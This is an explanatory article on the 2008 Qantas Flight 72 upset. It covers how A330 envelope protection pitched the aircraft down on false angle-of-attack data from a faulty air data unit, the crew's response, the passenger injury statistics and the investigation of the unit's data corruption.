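# Qantas Flight 72: when flight envelope protection acts on false air data

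## What is envelope protection, and what does it need to know?

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 from Singapore to Perth was cruising in calm air when its flight control computers twice forced the nose down to counter a stall that was not happening. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data units had sent the computers false readings, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

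The software that moved the nose is part of the aircraft's flight envelope protection. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it stays controllable and structurally sound, and envelope protection is flight control software that keeps the aircraft within that range. Airbus (2023) lists protections against stalling, overspeed, steep pitch and bank, and loads that would overstress the airframe, along with functions that call for more thrust when the aircraft is low on energy. The company extended protection to all of these limits with the A320 in 1988 and has made it standard on every aircraft programme since. It reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners that carry such protection. This is a manufacturer's figure, and new airliners differ from old ones in many ways besides their flight controls, so some of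 the reduction probably has other causes.

### Angle of attack and the stall

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight tilt, called the angle of attack. This is the angle between the oncoming air and the wing's chord line, which runs from its front edge to its back edge. It differs from pitch, the angle between the aircraft's body and the horizon. An aircraft that sinks with its nose level has a pitch of zero, but its angle of attack may be large because the air reaches it from below.

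Increasing the angle of attack increases lift until the angle reaches a critical value. Beyond that, the airflow over the wing becomes turbulent, lift drops rapidly, and the aircraft stalls. A pilot who feels the aircraft dropping may be tempted to raise the nose, but this increases the angle further and deepens the stall. Lowering the nose reduces the angle and restores lift, though the aircraft loses some height. The same movement in level cruise, when the aircraft has not stalled, causes an abrupt dive that throws anyone without a seat belt out of their seat.

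The ATSB reports that an A330's angle of attack normally lies between 1 and 10 degrees in all phases of flight, and between 2 and 3 degrees in cruise. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023), a note on flight testing, explains that at high altitude, with flaps and landing gear retracted, a large aircraft starts to shake as its angle of attack grows. Airbus sets the upper limit at the point where the shaking becomes bad enough to deter the crew from going further. The limit falls as the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises, so an aircraft cruising at Mach 0.82, as Flight 72 was, has less room before reaching it than a slower one. Test crews find the limit at a series of Mach numbers with the protections disabled, then tune the protection so that the aircraft stays inside the limit even when a pilot holds the stick fully back.

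### Fly-by-wire and the three control laws

Software can intervene like this because the A330 is fly-by-wire. On a conventional airliner, mechanical parts carry the pilot's movements to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. On the A330, the pilot moves a sidestick, a small lever beside the seat. Computers turn that movement, or the autopilot's commands, into electrical signals to the actuators, then sense how the surfaces respond and adjust the signals.

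The elevators, hinged panels on the tailplane, are the most important surfaces for controlling pitch. They can move up to 30 degrees to pitch the nose up and 15 degrees to pitch it down. The tailplane itself also tilts, more slowly, to hold longer-lasting changes so that the elevators need not stay deflected. The computers normally control this tilt, a function called autotrim, but the pilots can always set it by hand with a wheel between the seats.

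How much the software intervenes depends on which of three sets of rules, or control laws, is in force:

| Control law | When it applies | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary operation | All protections, including those for angle of attack, load, pitch, bank and high speed |
| Alternate | After certain failures, or combinations of them, in the flight controls or related systems | No high angle-of-attack protection; some others continue under different logic |
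| Direct | After further failures of redundant systems | None; the control surfaces move in proportion to the sidestick and pedals |

SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, also lists a mechanical backup below these three on Airbus types from the A320 to the A380. According to Airbus, the protections survive any single system failure, but some or all of them may be lost after certain multiple failures.

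The laws are ordered so that when the computers can no longer count on their inputs or on each other, they give up protection they could not provide reliably enough and leave more to the pilots. This also carries risk. When ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of another A330, Air France Flight 447, the flight control system rejected the air data and dropped to a law with fewer protections, as Flight Safety Foundation recounts, and a startled crew then had to fly the aircraft by hand.

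Two functions in the A330's control laws could push the nose down in response to a high angle of attack. One of them, high angle-of-attack protection, worked at any speed but only in normal law. Once the angle passed a set threshold, the computers commanded nose-down elevator until the angle fell back below the stall value. Airbus told the ATSB that this function could move the elevators by about 4 degrees in the conditions of Flight 72.

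At high Mach numbers and high angles of attack, the tips of swept wings can stall before the rest of the wing, which shifts the centre of lift forward and tends to raise the nose further. Anti pitch-up compensation countered this with up to 6 degrees of nose-down elevator. It acted only at Mach 0.65 or more with flaps and landing gear retracted, but in both normal and alternate law. If both functions triggered together, the computers summed their commands, which could total 10 of the 15 degrees of nose-down elevator available. On Flight 72, the pilots' sidestick inputs had no effect on pitch while the functions were active.

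### From the vane to the elevator

Both functions need the angle of attack, which the A330 measures with three small vanes on the forward fuselage that swing to line up with the passing air. One is on the left side and two are on the right, one below the other. Each vane sends two independent signals to its own air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which calculates where the aircraft is and how it is moving through the air and over the ground. The ADIRU processes the two signals only if they agree. It then corrects for a fixed 25-degree offset in the vane's position and for the setting of the flaps and the slats on the wing's front edge.

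The corrected value goes out 16 times a second and can be anywhere from -40 to +90 degrees. The range in ordinary flight is 1 to 10 degrees, so the format allows values that make no physical sense for an airliner in cruise.

The A330 has three ADIRUs of identical design, each working independently of the others. An ADIRU has two parts:

- The air data part (ADR) handles airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and similar quantities, about 30 in all.
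- The inertial part (IR) handles attitude, heading, position and other measures of motion, about 60 in all, which it derives from instruments inside the box.

The pilots can switch off each part separately, and in most cases one part can keep working if the other fails, though the two share some hardware, including the central processor. The air data part calculates every value except vertical speed afresh from the current measurements, so a corrupted angle of attack does not affect the next one. The inertial part builds each value on earlier ones, so its errors carry forward.

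Each ADIRU attaches a validity flag to its data to show whether other systems may use them. A unit that detects its own failure can flag its output as invalid, and the receiving computers then ignore it. The ATSB describes this self-detection as the main way of finding faults on the A330, with some receiving systems also comparing data between units. Self-detection works well for faults the unit notices, but a false value flagged as valid is much harder to deal with because nothing in the data marks it as wrong.

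All three ADIRUs send their data to each of three flight control primary computers, which the ATSB abbreviates as FCPCs and pilots call PRIMs. One primary computer, normally the first, acts as master. It computes the orders for every control surface and passes them to the other computers to carry out. The other two primary computers monitor the master and can take over from it. Two simpler secondary computers serve as backups and can also drive some of the surfaces.

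Each primary computer has two physically separate channels, each with its own processor, memory and power supply. The command channel calculates the orders and the monitor channel repeats the calculation. If the master's two channels disagree by more than a set amount for more than a set time, that computer drops out and another becomes master. A similar check compares the elevator's expected and actual positions, and a computer that fails it loses control of the elevator but keeps its other functions. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels so that a programming error in one would be unlikely to appear in the other.

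This design is a strong defence against a computer that miscalculates but a much weaker one against bad input, because both channels take their data from the same three ADIRUs and both teams worked from the same specification. A false angle of attack that the specification lets through will therefore pass in both channels. The algorithm that combined the three readings into one working angle was meant to keep such values out, but on Flight 72 it let one through.

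### The measured angle and the real one

Envelope protection therefore acts on the measured angle of attack, which is nearly always close enough to the real one for practical purposes. When the two differ significantly, the software has no other information about the wing, so it will correct the flight path for a condition the aircraft is not in.

Pilots can't easily catch the difference either, because the A330, like most aircraft types, did not display the angle of attack to its crew. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* relates that the French investigators of that accident noted this too. A crew has to infer the state of the wing from airspeed, pitch, the feel of the aircraft and the stall warning, and the stall warning uses the same vanes and ADIRUs as the protection.

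A protection can act when there is no danger, which is a false activation, or fail to act when there is danger, which is a missed activation. Measures against one tend to make the other more likely, and the A330's settings show how its designers balanced the two. In normal law, where the protection guards against a stall, the audible stall warning sounded only at an angle of attack of 23 degrees, a deliberately high value that avoided needless alarms. In alternate and direct law, which lack that protection, the warning compared the highest valid reading from the three angle-of-attack sensors with a threshold suited to the flight conditions, so one false high reading was enough to set it off. High angle-of-attack protection acted at once above 500 feet. Below that height, it acted only after the angle had stayed over the threshold for 2 seconds, which was long enough to screen out a brief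 false value where a needless dive would be most dangerous.

Older aircraft face the same trade-off with the stick pusher, a device that pushes the pilot's control column forward as a stall approaches. *Stall Protection Systems (SPS)*, a reference article, explains that usually at least two independent computers must agree before the device pushes, because failing to push is preferable to pushing by mistake. A companion article, *Stick Pusher*, adds that the designer must give the crew a way to override the device, since a failure may cause a push when no stall is approaching.

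A pilot cannot exceed a hard limit but can exceed a soft one by deliberate extra force or action. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the American pilots' union ALPA, attributes hard limits to Airbus and soft ones to Boeing, whose fly-by-wire controls grow heavier and give warnings near the edge of the envelope but still let the pilot go past it.

Regulators have no single rule on whether pilots should be able to override envelope protection. The FAA's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017), written by a group of authorities, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, uses "protection" as the general term and "limiting" only for functions that a pilot cannot override. The group decided to settle the question of override separately for each function. The *Special Condition for Flight Envelope Protection* from ANAC, the Brazilian regulator, defines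 angle-of-attack protection as non-overridable.

The group's members argued more about missed activation. Eight of their 14 dissenting opinions concerned how often a protection may be unavailable and where to specify that limit. The majority wanted the loss of a function that limits angle of attack to be "improbable", while Transport Canada wanted the rule to set a limit of one loss per 100,000 flight hours. Airbus thought the general rules on system failures were enough.

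The A330's limit on angle of attack is a hard limit, so a pilot cannot override it with the sidestick even when it activates falsely. The nose keeps pitching down until the angle of attack in the computer falls below the threshold, unless the crew have already switched off the air data part that is sending the false values. To do that, they must know which of the three parts it is.

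## What happened on board on 7 October 2008?

Flight 72 left Singapore at 01:32 UTC (09:32 in both Singapore and Perth) and levelled off at 37,000 feet half an hour later. The weather was fine, and the autopilot was flying. The ATSB reconstructed the rest of the flight from the aircraft's recorders and interviews with the crew.

The captain was Kevin Sullivan, a former US Navy fighter pilot with 13,592 flying hours, 2,453 of them in command of A330s. At 04:39 the first officer, Peter Lipsett, left for a rest break. Ross Hales, the second officer, whose job on long flights was to relieve the other two, took the right-hand seat. Sullivan later described the flight in several interviews and a book, and his account differs from the recorder data on some points.

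### Two minutes of conflicting warnings

At 04:40:26 ADIRU 1, one of the aircraft's three, began sending false data, for reasons that investigators never fully established. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected because the units' data disagreed, and Sullivan took manual control. Over the next two minutes, the cockpit voice recorder picked up at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. The stall and overspeed warnings were all brief, and none of the stall warnings played in full.

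In level cruise, a stall warning suggests that the aircraft is too slow and an overspeed warning that it is too fast. According to the Illawarra Mercury's *The untold story of QF72*, a feature drawn from interviews with Sullivan and the flight attendant Fuzzy Maiava, Sullivan saw at once that the two warnings could not both be true. The failing unit caused both by sending false airspeeds and false angles of attack. Many of the false angles were 50.6 degrees, more than twice the stall warning's threshold.

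Sullivan's main display took its data from the failing unit, and its airspeed and altitude readings were jumping about. Hales's display used the second unit and was steady. The standby instruments, which have their own air pressure probes, were also steady. Sullivan decided not to trust his own display and flew by Hales's display and the standby instruments.

He also tried the second autopilot, which relied mainly on the second unit. The aircraft had drifted to 37,180 feet during manual flight, and the autopilot began to bring it back. He disconnected the autopilot after 15 seconds, as the unreliable airspeed procedure required, and flew by hand from then on. In Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025), he said that flying straight and level at that height is "like balancing on the head of a pin".

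The A330 lists faults, and any action the crew must take, on a screen called the electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM). It listed a fault in the inertial part of the first ADIRU but none in the air data part, where the false angles of attack came from. None of the messages required urgent action or pointed to the flight controls. Sullivan was still not satisfied and asked Hales to get Lipsett back.

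### The first pitch-down

Hales was on the interphone to the cabin when the nose dropped at 04:42:27. The elevators had swung nose-down at about 15 degrees per second, and the aircraft fell 150 feet in the first two seconds. The ATSB's figures for this event and the one that followed are:

| | First pitch-down | Second pitch-down |
|---|---|---|
| Start (UTC) | 04:42:27 | 04:45:08 |
| Largest nose-down elevator angle | 10.3° | 5.4° |
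| Lowest pitch | 8.4° nose down | about 3.5° nose down |
| Lowest vertical acceleration | -0.80 g | +0.20 g |
| Height lost | 690 ft in 23 seconds | 400 ft in 15 seconds |
| Time the sidestick had no effect on pitch | about 1.8 seconds | about 2.8 seconds |

The recorder reads +1 g in level flight and zero when people on board are weightless. Below zero, the cabin accelerates downward faster than a person in free fall, so anyone without a seat belt hits the ceiling. The sensor is near the centre of gravity, and the acceleration at the back of the cabin probably went beyond -1.2 g.

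Some published figures differ because the ATSB's early reports gave a height loss of 650 feet and a landing at 13:50 local time. The final report corrected these to 690 feet and 13:32.

Sullivan pulled back on the sidestick about a second after the dive began, but the aircraft did not respond because the protection functions were overriding him. He told AIN (2017), an aviation news service, that he pulled almost to the stop, whereas the ATSB describes the recorded input as moderate.

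Sullivan then let go of the stick. In *No Man's Land*, his book about the flight, he says he was following a rule from his military flying that a pilot who is not in control should neutralise the controls. He also worried that if the computers suddenly gave control back while he was pulling back on the stick, the nose would rear up and the aircraft would stall. Letting go did not shorten the dive, but it reduced the risk of overcorrecting afterwards. Flight Safety Australia reports that he then made small nose-up inputs until the aircraft responded. He believes that most airline pilots would not have instinctively released the stick.

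Hales switched on the seat-belt sign and, 16 seconds after the dive began, told everyone over the public address system to sit down and fasten their belts. Both pilots were already wearing theirs, as procedures required, and neither was hurt.

### The reset and the second pitch-down

After returning to 37,000 feet, the crew worked through the ECAM list. For the inertial fault, they switched the captain's attitude and heading display to the third ADIRU. His air data still came from the first unit, and the messages had not yet included a step to change that. Another message reported a fault in the third primary computer and required them to turn it off and on again. They did so at 04:44:31, and 37 seconds later the aircraft pitched down again. Sullivan pulled back, got no response and, by his account, let go again.

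He concluded that the computer they had just reset was to blame. "It's the PRIM," he told Hales, according to the Illawarra Mercury. When the same computer faulted again, he decided to leave it alone.

The ATSB's reconstruction does not support this. The second primary computer, not the third, was acting as master when the second dive began. The third had dropped out earlier because its two channels sampled the false angles at slightly different moments and so calculated different elevator orders. Tests after the flight found no fault in any of the three computers that could explain the dives. The crew received a fault message for a computer that was working as designed, but no message about the false air data it was using.

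The second dive was milder, partly because the flight control system dropped from normal to alternate law during the dive and so lost high angle-of-attack protection. The computer faults also disabled autotrim, which usually remains available in alternate law, so the crew thought they were in direct law. Sullivan began trimming the aircraft manually. At the time, the message telling pilots to trim by hand appeared only in direct law.

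### Messages the crew could not clear

The ECAM has seven lines for warnings and cautions, listed by seriousness and then newest first. It removes a message when the fault goes away and lists it again if the fault returns. This suits a steady fault, but on Flight 72 the false data came and went continually. Messages kept vanishing and reappearing at the top of the list, and the crew could neither act on them properly nor clear them.

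The report printed after landing lists 21 different ECAM messages from the flight. Some reflected functions that had actually stopped for lack of good data, such as automatic braking and the ground proximity warning. Others were false, including messages about faults in both GPS receivers and in the heaters that keep ice off the captain's air data probes. The crew could not silence the constant alerts, which they described as a significant distraction. The ATSB's *Preliminary Factual Report, In-flight upset, Qantas Airbus A330* (2008) notes that the crew carried out the required actions, but this did not stop the false data or the failure messages.

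### The diversion to Learmonth

Sullivan disconnected the autothrust at 04:47:25 in case the false data reached the engine controls. Lipsett, who had a broken nose, got back to the flight deck 15 seconds later and reported injuries in the cabin. The crew decided to land as soon as possible at Learmonth, a remote airfield with a runway long enough for an A330. It was 154 km away at the time of the first dive.

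At 04:49:05 Lipsett made a PAN call, which signals an urgent situation that doesn't require immediate help, and asked to divert. An off-duty cabin manager then rang from the rear galley to report that a flight attendant and two passengers were seriously injured. Sullivan had Lipsett upgrade the call to a MAYDAY, the distress signal, at 04:54:25.

The aircraft's fault messages were also reaching Qantas maintenance staff in Sydney automatically, and at 04:56 Lipsett called them by satellite phone. At 05:10 they told the crew that the first ADIRU seemed to be the common factor, but other information about the elevators conflicted. They recommended no action. Later they suggested switching off the third primary computer if the crew saw fit. The crew did so at 05:20, but the warnings continued.

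The ECAM had already listed a fault in the first unit's air data part at 05:13, about half an hour after the first dive. The third ADIRU had generated this message after receiving bad data from the first. The required actions included switching off the faulty air data part, which would have stopped the false angles from reaching the flight control computers. The ATSB could not determine how long the message stayed on the screen, and the part's fault light never lit because only the first unit could turn it on. The crew left the air data source unchanged, and false angles continued until landing.

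Sullivan still had no explanation for the dives, so he had to plan for a third one close to the ground. He used what he called a high-energy approach, coming in steeper and faster than usual with the engines at idle. Navy pilots flew this approach in single-engine jets with suspected battle damage. The ATSB describes a cautious descent in wide left-hand circles at less than 330 knots, with a check of the flight controls above 10,000 feet.

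The false GPS faults prevented the crew from loading the satellite-guided approach into the flight management computer, so Sullivan flew a visual approach, lining up with the runway from about 28 km out. Hales controlled the cabin pressure by hand, and the crew prepared to brake manually.

The aircraft landed at 05:32, 50 minutes after the first dive. Sullivan recalled that the stall and overspeed warnings were still sounding as it taxied in. The ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate.

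### Injuries and seat belts

When the first dive began, the crew had finished the meal service, several passengers were on their way to or from the toilets, and the seat-belt sign was off because the flight had been smooth. Most people who were not belted in hit the ceiling. The impacts damaged or shifted 14 of the 22 ceiling panels in the rear section and 11 of the 28 in the centre. By the second dive, most passengers who had been out of their seats had returned and fastened their belts. The pilots told the cabin crew to stay strapped in for the rest of the flight in case of another dive, so flight attendants could do little more than call out medical advice from their seats while passengers helped those beside them.

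At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. Fifty-three of them received hospital treatment, and 12 of these were admitted, which is what the ATSB counted as a serious injury. The risk depended heavily on whether a person was wearing a seat belt when the first dive began:

| Position at the first pitch-down | People | Injured | Received hospital treatment | Admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
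| Seated, belt fastened | 83 | 31% | 7% | 2 |
| Seated, belt unfastened | 62 | 93% | 32% | 3 |
| Not seated | 31 | 97% | 52% | 6 |
| Not known | 139 | – | – | 1 |

The injury rates leave out people whose condition is unknown. Many of the belted passengers who were hurt had neck or back strain from the jolt, and four were struck by other passengers or by objects. One of the two admitted to hospital was a child with abdominal bruising from the belt, who was kept for observation. The other was a passenger who had neck pain during the dive and had a stroke before being admitted three days later.

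These figures are based on incomplete information. The ATSB sent passengers a questionnaire and received 98 responses, from about 35% of the adults on board. It also interviewed or corresponded with 21 other passengers, and many people gave information about those sitting near them. Even so, investigators knew the position and belt use of only 164 of the 303 passengers.

Of the 141 in that group who were seated, 81 (57%) had their belts fastened. The true share was probably higher, because the investigators made a particular effort to find people who had not been wearing belts. That bias is unlikely to explain the gap in injuries between belted and unbelted passengers. The ATSB believes it identified nearly everyone who received hospital treatment, so the passengers it knows least about mostly had minor injuries or none. Many of them were probably belted, and counting them would further lower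 the share of belt wearers who received hospital treatment.

Some injured people are also missing from the count. The ATSB inferred from damage above the seats that at least eight people in the rear section and two in the centre had probably hit the overhead fittings, though no one had reported their position or belt use. Six other passengers said their belts had been fastened but came undone. Investigators found that the buckle on a very loose belt could catch under the armrest and open, but they could not confirm that this had happened and left the six out of the belt figures.

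After take-off, the cabin crew had asked passengers to keep their belts fastened whenever they were seated. But 12 of the seated respondents thought belts were necessary only for take-off, landing or when the sign was lit, and 11 of those 12 had theirs unfastened. Of the 29 respondents who were seated without a belt, ten had just been to the toilet, were about to go, or had forgotten to refasten the belt on their return, and nine gave no particular reason. Of seated adults aged up to 45, 43% wore a belt, compared with 67% of older passengers.

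The ATSB counted only physical injuries, though many people on board also reported significant stress or anxiety. Doctors later diagnosed Sullivan and Maiava with post-traumatic stress disorder. The first dive threw Maiava into the ceiling of the rear galley. By the time he spoke to the Illawarra Mercury, he had undergone six operations and had not returned to paid work. Sullivan took eight months off and went back to flying, but left Qantas in 2016.

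## How did the air data unit come to send false values marked as valid?

The ATSB concluded that the first ADIRU measured and calculated its air data correctly but probably corrupted some of the values while preparing them for sending. The corrupted values appeared as data spikes, brief false values in an otherwise correct stream. In the first spike that the flight data recorder captured, the recorded angle of attack went from 2.1 degrees to 50.6 and back to 2.1 in three successive samples, one second apart. The sizes of the spikes were the investigators' best clue to what had happened inside the unit.

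### The data word

The ADIRU sends each value as a "word" of 32 bits (ones and zeros) in a format called ARINC 429, an industry standard for passing data between aircraft systems. The word has five fields:

| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 8 | A code for the quantity, such as altitude or angle of attack |
| Source/destination identifier | 2 | Where the word comes from or where it is going |
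| Data | 19 | The value itself |
| Validity flag | 2 | Whether other systems may use the value |
| Parity bit | 1 | A check for damage during transmission |

The validity flag has four settings. "Failure warning" means that the unit has found a failure that makes the value unreliable, and "no computed data" means that it cannot calculate the value for some other reason. "Functional test" counts as invalid in flight. Only the fourth setting, "normal operation", marks a value as valid in flight. The ATSB defines it to mean that the transmitting system "detected no problems with the output data". The unit therefore sends a false value as valid whenever its own tests miss the fault.

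The sending hardware sets the parity bit so that the whole word contains an odd number of ones, and a receiver that counts an even number rejects the word. This catches a bit that changes in transit, but it can't show whether the value was correct when sent.

The data field holds only a number. Each bit is worth twice as much as the one before it, and the label determines what the number measures. If a value is sent with the wrong label, the receiver will read it on the wrong scale and get a precise but meaningless result.

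### An altitude read as an angle

The four data bits that matter here have these values:

| Bit | In an altitude word | In an angle-of-attack word |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 32,768 ft | 45° |
| 26 | 16,384 ft | 22.5° |
| 25 | 8,192 ft | 11.25° |
| 24 | 4,096 ft | 5.625° |

When Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet, its altitude word had bits 27 and 24 set, which together represent 36,864 feet. Smaller bits supplied the remaining 136 feet. Read as an angle of attack, bits 27 and 24 represent 45 and 5.625 degrees. Their sum, 50.625 degrees, exactly matches the false angle on the recorder. The smaller bits would add less than 0.2 degrees, too little for the recorder to register.

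The same arithmetic works for a spike later in the flight. At 05:11:57 the aircraft was descending through 12,492 feet, which sets bits 25 and 24 (8,192 plus 4,096 feet). Read as an angle, those bits give 11.25 plus 5.625, or 16.875 degrees, the value of the spike recorded at that moment.

The false Mach numbers are much stronger evidence than the two matches, which could be a coincidence. In cruise, when the true Mach number was about 0.82, most of the Mach spikes were 0.128, the value the altitude bits give when read as a Mach number. As the aircraft descended, the spikes changed with its altitude. Overall, 88% of the Mach spikes exactly matched the altitude at the time, compared with only 28% of the airspeed spikes.

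Altitude probably turns up so often because the unit transmits four versions of it, each 16 times a second, and sends most other air data less frequently. A fault that mixed up labels and values at random would therefore tend to pick up an altitude.

The angle-of-attack spikes fit this explanation less well than the Mach spikes. The recorded spikes took only three values, with 29 at 50.625 degrees, eight at 16.875 and 18 at 5.625. (These add up to 55, but the ATSB's text gives 42.) One spike of 50.625 degrees came after the descent had begun, and only the first of the 16.875-degree spikes matched the altitude. A reading of 5.625 degrees would require an altitude between 4,096 and about 4,350 feet, but the aircraft was still at 12,492 feet more than 11 minutes after the first of these spikes. Some values may have stayed in the unit's memory and been sent again later, or come from another quantity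 that was not changing. The ATSB could not tell which, because the two data recorders stored only 16 of the unit's roughly 90 quantities, most of them once a second.

Mislabelling could also account for some of the false warnings. Along with its measurements, the unit sends a status word containing 17 indicators. Five of its bits show whether the heaters on the captain's air data probes are working, and another sets off the overspeed warning, whatever airspeed the unit is sending. If the unit labelled another quantity's value as this status word, it could set off an overspeed warning or a message about a failed heater. The ATSB considered this the likely source of both on Flight 72 but could not identify the quantity involved.

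### Why the unit's own checks passed

The ADIRU's central processor module calculates each value, tests whether it falls within set limits, joins it to a label and a validity flag, and queues the resulting word. A separate module then adds the parity bit and transmits the word. The investigators found the faulty step by looking for the effects an error at each stage would have had.

An error during calculation would have spread to other values. The unit uses the angle of attack to correct its altitude, and altitude to correct its Mach number, so a false angle at this stage should have disturbed the altitude as well. The recorded data showed no such link.

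The unit also ran its range test before the data were corrupted. The test allows Mach numbers from 0 to 1, yet the unit sent two values of 1.016 as valid. It also sent several airspeeds below 30 knots as valid, although the test should have set them to zero and flagged them as invalid. The test worked properly during the landing, when the aircraft's real speed fell below the same limits. Even if it had run after the corruption, it would not have caught the false angles of attack, because they all fell within the wide range it allowed.

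The parity check could not catch a word that already had the wrong label when it reached the transmitting module, because that module sets the parity bit to match whatever word it receives. Both data recorders discard words that fail the parity check, and both stored many of the spikes, so those spikes had passed it.

The evidence places the fault in the steps between the range test and the addition of the parity bit. The processor module was also the only part of the unit that could directly affect the air data, the inertial data and the memory for fault records, all of which went wrong on Flight 72.

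The unit ran many other tests on itself, but none covered those steps:

- **Wraparound test.** The unit sent a dummy word of alternating ones and zeros and read it back. This tested the transmitters, and the dummy word revealed nothing about the labels on real data. The test probably did notice a brief problem at 04:40, because the unit sent a maintenance message then. The crew would have seen a warning only if the test had failed three times in a row on all eight of the air data outputs.
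- **Software checks.** The unit regularly verified its program, and timers would have shut it down if the processor had frozen. The program was intact and the processor kept running.
- **Comparison with pitch.** In straight and level flight at Mach 0.75 or above, the unit compared its angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. A difference of 0.6 degrees or more triggered a message for maintenance staff, which the crew would not have seen. The test relied on the unit's inertial data, which the unit had already flagged as invalid, so it was probably not running.
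- **Comparison with the other two units.** This looked for differences of more than 3 degrees between the three angles of attack, but it ran only during take-off.

The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had estimated that the built-in tests would detect 98.5% of failures in the processor module. The ATSB accepted that testing every processing step would have made the unit more complex and possibly slower and less reliable.

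The tests caught the failure in the inertial part. Within five seconds of the first bad data, the unit was flagging inertial values as invalid, which is why the crew saw a fault message for that part. Because inertial errors accumulate, the unit's groundspeed value climbed to the range test's limit of 1,000 knots and stayed there. The air data returned to normal after each spike, so the tests had little to detect. For about a minute, the unit intermittently flagged its altitude or airspeed as invalid, but the flight data recorder shows no such flags from 04:41:38 until 05:06:48, a period that includes both dives.

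It is less clear how the unit paired labels with the wrong values. It stored each word in its queue as two halves, with the label and the smallest data bits in one half and the largest data bits in the other. If it joined halves from two different words, the result could be a Mach label with most of an altitude value. Northrop Grumman considered 24 possible mechanisms and found only this one plausible. It fits Mach number and airspeed, which shared a place in the queue with altitude, but not angle of attack, which did not. Nor does it explain the false heater messages, which came mostly from bits stored in the same half as the label. The ATSB therefore reached no conclusion about the exact mechanism.

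### The same unit in September 2006

The ADIRU had failed in this way before, on 12 September 2006, when it was in the same position on the same aircraft. The aircraft was flying from Hong Kong to Perth at night as Qantas Flight 68. The crew received stall and overspeed warnings and a stream of fault messages that changed too fast to read. The second autopilot stayed engaged, and the aircraft did not pitch down. About half an hour later, the crew noticed a weak, intermittent fault light for the air data part of the unit. They switched that part off and the warnings stopped.

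Maintenance staff realigned the unit, tested it, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. The unit then worked without reported problems for two years. The ATSB thought Qantas had good reasons for not investigating further, because the event looked like nuisance messages and units of this kind often develop faults that clear after a restart. Qantas's records for 2003 to 2008 contain 119 events with ADIRU fault messages, and only the three data-spike events appeared to involve false data that the unit had not detected. The third was in December 2008, in a different unit on another Qantas A330.

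These three are the only known cases in over 128 million hours of operation by this ADIRU model. There may have been others, because airlines did not normally tell the manufacturer about faults unless they sent the unit back. The manufacturer knew of a similar but much more common fault called "dozing", in which a unit stopped sending data and, as on Flight 72, failed to save its fault records. The manufacturer identified about 100 such events a year in 2008 and 2009 but never found the cause. Dozing posed little danger, because other systems can easily detect when a unit stops sending data.

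Two of the three data-spike failures occurred in the same unit, although more than 8,000 units of this model were in service. If the failures occurred at random, the chance of any two of the three involving the same unit would be about 3 in 8,000. The ATSB concluded that the two affected units probably had a slight hardware weakness. Both dated from August 2002, and their processor modules were only 42 places apart in the production sequence. The manufacturer had not recorded which batches of chips went into each module, so investigators could not work out how many other units might share the weakness.

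### The search for a trigger

A weakness alone could not explain why the unit worked normally for years and then failed mid-flight. The failure continued until the unit lost power, and then the unit worked normally again. This suggested that a single event had started the failure, rather than each spike having a separate cause. According to the aviation news service FlightGlobal, the investigation concluded that a "single, rare type of trigger event" probably combined with a "marginal susceptibility" in the hardware.

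The ATSB assessed these possible triggers:

| Possible trigger | Main evidence | ATSB assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Most units ran the same software, so a bug should have affected many of them | Very unlikely |
| Corrupted software | The software was intact after the flight, and the unit had received a new version since 2006 | Very unlikely |
| Hardware fault | Inspections under a microscope and tests of each module found nothing relevant | Very unlikely |
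| Temperature, vibration and similar stresses | The unit passed tests close to its design limits, and conditions on the three flights were normal | Very unlikely |
| Interference from the aircraft's own systems | Measurements on the aircraft were below the design limits, but investigators could not recreate the exact conditions of the flight | Unlikely |
| Interference from phones, laptops or cargo | Investigators found no suspicious source, and the unit withstood much stronger signals | Very unlikely |
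| Interference from outside the aircraft | The unit withstood much stronger signals, and no other system on the aircraft was affected | Very unlikely |
| Particle strike | The unit had limited protection, and no one tested the affected units for this | Not enough evidence to estimate |

Electromagnetic interference on the unit's output wires would have changed bits at random, producing many data words with bad parity or invalid labels. But almost all the recorded words were well formed, and many of the spikes repeated the same few values.

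A naval communication station near Learmonth attracted a lot of public attention as a possible source of interference. It transmits at a very low frequency with a power of about one megawatt, and it was transmitting during all three failures, which happened within 1,000 km of Learmonth. But Flight 72 was 170 km from the station, and the ATSB estimated that the signal could have induced a current of only 0.0059 milliamperes in the aircraft's wiring. The design standard required equipment to withstand 150 milliamperes, about 25,000 times as much.

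The station had used the same frequency for over ten years while many aircraft with this ADIRU model flew nearby. In May 2009, investigators flew the accident aircraft around and directly over the station for about two hours and could not measure any effect on the wiring near the unit. All three failures happened on aircraft of an airline that often flew in this region, so their locations are weak evidence that the station caused them.

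### Particle strikes

High-energy particles from space strike the upper atmosphere and create showers of other particles, including neutrons, which are about 300 times as common at 40,000 feet as on the ground. A neutron that hits a computer chip can leave enough electric charge to change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. This change is called a single event upset, and it is the most common type of single event effect, which is any disturbance of a chip by one particle.

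Most upsets do no harm because new data soon replace the false bit. But if the particle changes a bit the processor uses to run its program, the processor may freeze or keep running incorrectly until someone restarts it. Such a fault would start suddenly, continue until a restart and leave no damage for investigators to find, as the failure on Flight 72 did.

The ADIRU model was susceptible to such strikes. Specialists who tested similar memory chips for the manufacturer in 1993 estimated that the unit's main memory would suffer an upset about every 75 days in polar flight at 45,000 feet, and they recommended that the manufacturer consider better protection. One such protection, error detection and correction, stores extra bits so that a computer can find and repair a changed bit. The manufacturer added it to a redesigned processor module in late 2002, too late to be included in the two units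 that failed.

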